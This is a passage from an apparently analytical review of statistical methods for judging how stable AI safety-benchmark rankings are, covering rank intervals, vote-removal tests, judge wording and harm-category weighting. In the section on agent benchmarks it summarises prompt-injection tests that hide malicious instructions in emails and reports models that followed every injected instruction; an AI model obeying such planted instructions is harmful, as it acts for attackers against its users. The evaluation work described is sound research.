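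*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects and 100 differently worded versions of the instructions. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer counted as a separate observation, but when each subject counted as one observation, the intervals overlapped and three models could each have been fourth.

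They also recommend deciding how large a difference must be to matter. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a test checks whether one model is better than another by more than 2 points. Without a margin, a benchmark with thousands of prompts can show statistically significant differences that are too small for any purchaser to care about.

#### One model or all of them

An interval with 95% marginal coverage has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one particular model. In a table of 50 models, two or three such intervals will miss the true rank on average. Simultaneous coverage of 95% gives a 95% chance that all the intervals in the table contain their models' true ranks. Marginal coverage is enough for a purchaser who settled on a model before seeing the results, but not for someone who picks the winner from the table, because a lucky model is more likely to be the winner. Simultaneous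 intervals are usually wider.

Both kinds of interval assume that the benchmark's makers calculate them once, after testing a preset number of prompts. In practice, the makers may check the standings during testing and stop when the order seems clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% led to at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

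Their alternative starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and removes those that the results contradict. For each pair, it measures the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who repeatedly bets that one model will outscore the other. At any point, the makers can report what the remaining orderings have in common. On a fixed benchmark, this works only if the prompts come in random order, so a maker who tests all the hate prompts first and then all the self-harm prompts can't use it.

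#### Predicting the rank in a new category

Neuhof and Benjamini also describe how to calculate an interval for a model's rank in a new category. They calculate its rank interval in each existing category, sort the lower and upper ends, and drop a small share at each extreme. The resulting interval has a guaranteed chance of containing the model's true rank in the next category if that category comes from the same distribution as the existing ones.

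The guarantee is weak when there are few categories. With *N* categories, the chance of a miss is at least 2/(*N* + 1) unless the interval covers every rank. Four categories therefore allow at most 60% confidence, AILuminate's 12 allow 85% and SORRY-Bench's 44 allow 96%, before any allowance for errors in the ranks within categories. If the makers take the ranks within version 1's categories as exact, the 60% interval for A is rank 1 alone, and specialised advice is one of the categories it misses. In their own analysis of 44 prediction models on 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini settled for a 45% guarantee.

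Bootstrap rank intervals work badly when models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, they contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

### Removing the most influential data

Random resampling tests whether a ranking holds when the data vary by chance, but a ranking can pass this test and still depend on a handful of results. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) checked for this by searching for the smallest set of data whose removal changes the leader.

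Huang and colleagues used 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If θ is a model's score, the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))). Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that most supported the leader, and recalculated all the scores. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

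Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which let several models share a place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still brought another model into the group in first place. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the original leader stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. In the eight other datasets they tested, the original leader stayed on top in every trial.

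The search gives only an upper limit on how many votes it takes, so failing to find a small set doesn't prove that none exists. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied the same votes and needed five removals, or three votes with reversed outcomes. They also chose one pair of neighbouring models in each dataset and looked for changes that would make them swap ranks. Moving the lower-ranked model's confidence interval entirely above the other's took about thirteen times as many changes on average as only reversing the order of their scores.

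Some rankings are much more stable. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader.

The same check works on safety prompts. With 1,000 prompts per category in version 2, A violates the rules on 200 advice prompts and C on 100, so A fails at least 100 prompts that C passes. Removing 11 of them, or 0.3% of the benchmark, puts A ahead of C. Removing 114 advice prompts that A fails and B passes would be enough to put A ahead of B. The benchmark's makers should then read the prompts the search finds. If several are mistranslated or harmless, that is a reason to remove them. If the prompts are sound, removing them would be cheating, and the result shows only that the two models are close.

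### Can a committee's categories count as a random sample?

The bootstrap over categories and the interval for a new category both treat the existing categories as a random sample. Committees don't choose harm categories at random, but there is a case for the assumption because a committee with other members, or the same one a year later, would probably have produced a different list. The published list is then one of many reasonable lists, and a purchaser has no special reason to prefer it. Treating the categories as fixed hides this source of uncertainty. Neuhof and Benjamini also treat MMLU's subjects as a random sample, though nobody drew them at random, because otherwise their tests could not support conclusions about subjects outside the benchmark.

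The main objection to an interval based on random sampling of categories is that new categories differ systematically from old ones. Committees tend to start with harms that are grave and easy to define, then add others because a risk is new or because current models handle it badly. Rankings are most likely to change on harms that developers have not yet trained their models to avoid, and these harms are also more likely to become new categories, so the interval will be too narrow.

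Categories also overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent categories would. In the invented benchmark, B is 1 point behind A and C is 2 points behind B on each of violent crime, hate and self-harm, so these three count as a single category for ranking purposes. If a purchaser cares about exactly the listed categories, for example because a contract names them, there is no larger population of categories to sample from, and only the choice of prompts adds uncertainty.

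The random-sample assumption is therefore reasonable for estimating how much a ranking depends on one committee's choices, but too optimistic for forecasting the next version. Makers who have revised their benchmark several times can test the assumption against their own records. For each past revision, they would calculate every model's rank interval from the old categories, then count how many models' ranks under the new categories fell inside their intervals. If intervals that were supposed to contain the new rank at least 60% of the time did so only 30% of the time, the makers should stop using them as forecasts.

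### What to publish beside a ranking

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report to accompany any model ranking. The report includes a correction for luck in the top scores, a table of how often each model takes each rank when the tasks are resampled, a rank interval for each model, and tiers of models whose intervals share a rank. Each resample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark, because full-size resamples give unreliable results when models are nearly tied.

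One resampling analysis used results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The two leading models tied at 79.2%, which fell to 78.3% after a correction for the selection effect of picking the top scorers. They ranked first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and 13 models shared the top tier. On a safety benchmark, the same selection effect would make the best model's violation rate look too low.

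This report covers uncertainty about tasks, treating them as independent draws from one population. A safety benchmark also needs entries on its categories, and the table shows what those entries would have been for both versions of the invented benchmark.

| Entry | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A | B |
| Leader after leaving out one category at a time | A in all four runs | B in three runs, A without specialised advice |
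| Lowest r* of the leader against any rival | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Leader's rank interval, with categories as observations | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Rate in an added category that would cost the leader first place | More than 8 points above B's | More than 10 points above C's or 11 above A's |

Version 1's entries look at least as good as version 2's in every row except the last, the only row about a category that does not exist yet. Benchmark makers should publish that row even though it is calculated for a hypothetical case.

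The makers should also publish each model's violation rate by category, so that buyers can apply their own weights. For the rank intervals, they should state the confidence level, whether it applies to each model separately or to all of them together, and whether prompts or categories count as observations. They should make these choices before they see the results. In version 2, A's share of first places ranges from 0% to 47% depending on the procedure, so choosing afterwards would let a maker present the same ranking as stable or unstable.

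## What stability studies of safety rankings have found

Most studies of how stable safety rankings are have varied the benchmark or the judge, not the list of harm categories. The closest comparison to a category change is running the same models on benchmarks for different risks, and in the one study that did this, the models' order changed a great deal. Changing the judge also changed violation rates greatly, but it mostly reordered models in the middle of the ranking.

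### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks covering three risk categories. AgentHarm tests misuse by giving an agent openly harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection by hiding malicious instructions in data the agent reads, such as emails. ODCV-Bench tests misalignment by pressuring the agent to meet a performance target at the expense of ethical or legal rules.

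Li and colleagues ran 50 cases per model on AgentHarm and InjecAgent and 250 on AgentDojo. They took the ODCV-Bench results from that benchmark's release. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outcomes for six of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
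| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the least safe on InjecAgent and the second safest on ODCV-Bench.

To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. For *m* rankings of *n* models without ties,

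W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give 1/*m* on average, or 0.25 for four. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). That corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. Ten of the 11 models tied at 0% on InjecAgent, so the treatment of ties matters. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, still below the value for unrelated rankings.

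The test would also miss moderate agreement. With four rankings of 11 models, W has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of nearly 0.3 between pairs of rankings.

The strongest rank correlation between two benchmarks was negative, with a Kendall's tau of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. Of the 60 pairs of models that neither benchmark tied, the two benchmarks ranked 47 in opposite order. The raw p-value was 0.016, but the correlation was not significant after correction for six comparisons. No other pair of benchmarks had a tau above 0.45 in absolute value. AgentHarm and InjecAgent reached about 0.45 only because Grok 4.20 was last on both, and it was last on InjecAgent because of a single failed case out of 50.

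The AgentDojo results need checking. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every injected instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. They attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, and note that the ranking was similar across AgentDojo's settings. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus a security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo attack rates would be inverted in every setting. Correcting this would raise W to about 0.56 and make Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. The published scores are not enough to determine which reading is right.

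AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, which this question doesn't affect, also agree only weakly on how models rank. Kendall's tau between their rankings is about 0.21, and they put 19 of 49 model pairs in opposite orders. Small samples explain part of this disagreement. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 scored 4%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 13%, and GLM-5.1 scored 12%, with an interval of 6% to 24%. Ten of the 11 models scored between 4% and 20%, so chance could account for much of their order.

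These benchmarks also differ in scoring method and tool access, not only in risk category. AgentHarm uses human-written rubrics and a judge model, AgentDojo checks automatically whether the attack succeeded, and ODCV-Bench uses a panel of four judge models. ODCV-Bench gives the agent open access to tools, while the others restrict it to a fixed set. Any of these differences could be why a model ranks lower on one benchmark than on another.

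Model rankings mostly held when the method stayed the same. AgentDojo places its attacks in several settings, including banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Rankings in the four settings with enough models correlated at a tau of 0.76 to 0.92, so 4% to 12% of model pairs changed order between settings. The settings differ in subject but test the same kind of attack, so moving between them is more like adding prompts to an existing category than adding a new category.

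### Five moderators on seven benchmarks

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models as content moderators, which decide whether a text is harmful enough to flag. Moderation is a different skill from responding safely, but Hu's analysis is the closest of these studies to leaving out one category at a time. Hu combined seven benchmarks of about 200 items each, half harmful and half harmless, on subjects from broad harms and jailbreak prompts to moral judgements and implicit hate.

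Hu's main ranking covers five general-purpose models, ranked by macro-F1, which measures decision quality with equal weight on the harmful and harmless classes, and by calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the full result (Spearman's rho).

| Change | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop XSTest or WildGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 |
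| Drop BeaverTails, Ethics, ToxiChat or ToxiGen | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Drop Aegis | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Keep 150 items per benchmark | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Keep 100 items per benchmark | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Keep 50 items per benchmark | 0.99 | 0.87 |

With five models, a rho of 0.90 means that two models with adjacent ranks swapped places. A rho of 0.70 means that one model moved two places and two others moved one each. The macro-F1 ranking is so stable because the models' scores are far apart, ranging from 0.824 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.443 for Llama-3.1-8B, with at least 0.03 between adjacent models. By contrast, the calibration errors of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B differ by only 0.002.

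Dropping one of seven benchmarks is also a mild change, since it only raises each remaining benchmark's weight from 14% to 17%. Ranking the models on one benchmark at a time is a stricter test. The table does this using the average of each model's false-alarm rate and miss rate, in percent, calculated from Hu's published figures.

| Benchmark | Gemma | Qwen | Mistral | OLMo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
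| BeaverTails | 24.5 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| XSTest | 17.0 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 48.5 |
| Ethics | 15.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| WildGuard | 18.5 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 44.5 |
| Aegis | 18.0 | 22.5 | 34.5 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| ToxiChat | 10.0 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| ToxiGen | 17.5 | 20.0 | 30.5 | 36.5 | 47.5 |

Gemma has the lowest error, alone or tied, on six of the seven benchmarks, and Llama has the highest on six. OLMo-2-7B ranges from tied for first on WildGuard to last on BeaverTails. Gemma loses its overall lead if Ethics, BeaverTails and Aegis are all removed, because Qwen has a slightly lower average error on the remaining four.

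Hu also tested four models built for moderation, each with its own list of harms. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of all harmful items and most of those in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 harm categories. A moderator trained on one taxonomy can therefore look much worse when a benchmark adopts a broader one.

### Weighting categories by how often they occur

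Yu and colleagues proposed weighting categories by how common each harm is in real chats:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

They applied this to four categories of AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark derived from government regulations and company policies, using refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and query shares from WildChat. The last two columns give the result per 10,000 queries, first as published and then as calculated with the formula.

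| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | As published | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 115 | 15 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 12 | 90 |

The published figures for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula. Whether one uses the published figures or those the formula gives, a single category supplies 85% to 90% of the total, and self-harm and hate contribute almost nothing. Yu and colleagues included only one model, so their calculation doesn't test a ranking.

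The same weights would change the ranking in version 1 of the invented benchmark. If violent crime takes the share for violence and extremism, sexual content gets 86% of the total weight. The overall scores become 2.9 for A, 7.3 for B and 5.9 for C. B and C swap places because B is weakest on sexual content. These weights reflect how often users would meet a harmful response but not how bad it would be, so a purchaser might reasonably give self-harm far more than its 0.7%.

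Weighting by exposure can also make a safety ranking mostly reflect how widely each chatbot is used. Yu and colleagues tested three chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. But gpt-5.6-sol's estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high, largely because Yu and colleagues assumed that its platform reaches 59% of teenagers and claude-sonnet-5's reaches 3%.

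### Rewording the judge's instructions

The mean tau in Zhang's experiment was 0.89, and the reversals were concentrated in particular pairs. The table shows how often at least two of the 12 judge instructions produced different orders for a pair when Zhang redrew the HarmBench prompts.

| Pair of models | Redraws with a reversal |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 67.9% |
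| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 11.7% |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% |
| Each of the other eight pairs | 1.0% or less |

DeepSeek V3's last place in the ranking is stable, but first place is not, although Zhang describes both as stable. MiniMax M2 was the safest model, or tied for safest, under all 12 instructions on the original prompts, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 reversed in about half of the redraws.

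These percentages overstate how often a reader would see a different ranking, because one unusual instruction out of 12 is enough for a pair to count as reversed. On the original prompts, only two pairs of models swapped order. GLM-5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under two instructions, by at most 1.8 percentage points, and Sonnet had a lower rate than Kimi K2.5 under one, by 0.6 points.

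The violation rates changed much more than the ranking did. The average over the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% across instructions. The ranking held because stricter wording raised most models' rates together, though by different factors. DeepSeek V3's rate was 4.2 times GPT-4.1's under the mildest instruction and 7.2 times under the strictest. A benchmark that grades models relative to a reference model would therefore have shown a large change, even though the two models kept their order.

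Copyright accounts for most of this variation. Its scores varied by 39.6 points and it makes up a quarter of the prompts, so it could contribute up to 9.9 of the 11.9 points between the lowest and highest averages. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Dropping copyright would probably also remove most of HarmBench's sensitivity to the judge's wording.

The format of the instructions can also change which kind of error a model makes. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model went from mostly raising false alarms to mostly missing harmful content, or the reverse. Before the swap, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions in the Ethics benchmark and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. Afterward, it missed 2% and flagged 73%.

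### Deciding what an ambiguous response is worth

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, kept the responses and verdicts fixed and changed only the scoring. They tested 26 small models (124 million to 4 billion parameters) on five benchmarks. On four of them, each response scored 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe and 0.5 if it was ambiguous (gibberish, for example). They then recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or left out altogether.

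A model's average score is its share of safe responses plus *c* times its share of ambiguous ones, where *c* is the score given to an ambiguous response. Suppose one model gives 30% safe, 60% ambiguous and 10% harmful responses, and another gives 50%, 10% and 40%. The second model scores higher than the first if *c* is below 0.4 and lower if *c* is above 0.4.

Shaik and colleagues report that model rankings changed substantially on HarmBench, AIR-Bench 2024 and SALAD-Bench, but not on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, plainly unsafe prompts. They compared a GPT judge with a Llama judge on 16 of the models. A model's rank range is the distance between its best and worst rank across the scoring rules.

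| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous responses, GPT judge | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous responses, Llama judge | 47% | 3% |
| Average rank range, GPT judge | 7.44 | 0.75 |
| Average rank range, Llama judge | 4.50 | 1.19 |

Models' ranks varied by an average of 7.44 places, about half the 15 places a model could move in a list of 16. The number of ambiguous responses caused this variation, not general disagreement between judges. On Simple Safety Tests, one judge called a response safe and the other called it harmful in 11% of cases, compared with 4% on HarmBench, yet the scoring rule hardly affected the order of models on Simple Safety Tests.

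The effect is probably much smaller for large models, which gave far fewer ambiguous responses on AIR-Bench. But benchmarks with only two verdicts also choose a value for *c*, because a judge that must call gibberish either violating or not violating in effect sets it to 0 or 1. Readers can't tell from the score which value was used.

### Category effects next to judge effects

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) studied capability tests, sorting the questions of 54 benchmarks into shared categories based on subject rather than harm, and ranked 15 downloadable models on each category. 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science and a category combining art and sports. The median model's best and worst ranks across six subjects were five places apart.

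The table puts these results on one scale, the share of reversed pairs. Where a study published only tau, that share is calculated as (1 − tau)/2, which assumes no ties.

| What changed | Source | Models | Tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, from AgentDojo to ODCV-Bench | Li and colleagues | 12 | −0.53 | 78% (22% if the AgentDojo scores are upside down) |
| Benchmark, from AgentHarm to ODCV-Bench | Li and colleagues | 11 | 0.21 | 39% |
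| Subject, from science to art and sports | *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* | 15 | 0.41 | 29.5% |
| Judge model and instructions | Zhang | 6 | 0.74 | 13% |
| Setting within AgentDojo | Li and colleagues | up to 12 | 0.76 to 0.92 | 4% to 12% |
| Judge instructions only | Zhang | 6 | 0.89 | 5.5% |

On these figures, changing what a benchmark tests reorders models more than changing how its judge evaluates responses. A stricter judge mostly raises the models' failure rates together, while a new risk exposes weaknesses that differ between models. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, and closely matched models swap places more easily. The ambiguity study's results can't be put on the same scale, but its rank ranges show that when many verdicts are unclear, the scoring rule can affect rankings as much as what the benchmark tests.

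First and last places changed least when researchers changed the judge's wording or dropped one benchmark from a larger set. Models at the ends have a neighbour on only one side, and the gap to it is often wide, as it is for DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues' results show no such stability when the kind of risk changes. Claude Opus 4.6 went from first on ODCV-Bench to joint last on AgentDojo, much as A does between the two versions of the invented benchmark. However, the open question about AgentDojo's scores also applies to this example.

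A single category tends to determine the ranking when it has a large weight and models' scores on it differ widely. Sexual content is such a category under WildChat weights, as is specialised advice in version 2 of the invented benchmark.

### The study that is still missing

None of the five safety studies recomputes a ranking on subsets of one benchmark's harm categories or compares two versions of the same taxonomy on the same models, though such studies may exist elsewhere. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* comes closest to resampling categories. It simulates 100 test sets for each of several ways of sampling questions, but it measures capability rather than safety.

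The available studies provide only weak evidence about whether safety rankings stay stable when harm categories change. Zhang compared six models and Hu ranked five, which gives 15 and 10 pairs, and many of those pairs had scores too far apart to change order. The models Hu ranked are also small, and differences between current leading models may be much narrower. Li and colleagues tested more models but changed the risk, the tools and the scoring method at the same time.

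Researchers could resample the harm categories in the item-level HarmBench scores that HELM Safety publishes for dozens of models, without collecting new responses or changing the judge. Copyright is the obvious category to drop first because it has the most prompts.

SORRY-Bench's removal of impersonation is the simplest real case for comparing taxonomy versions. Anyone with the category rates for its 56 models could rank them with and without impersonation and count the pairs of models that change order, though removing one category in 45 would probably reorder few of them. Adding a category to a benchmark with a dozen categories would be a stronger test, but it would take more work.
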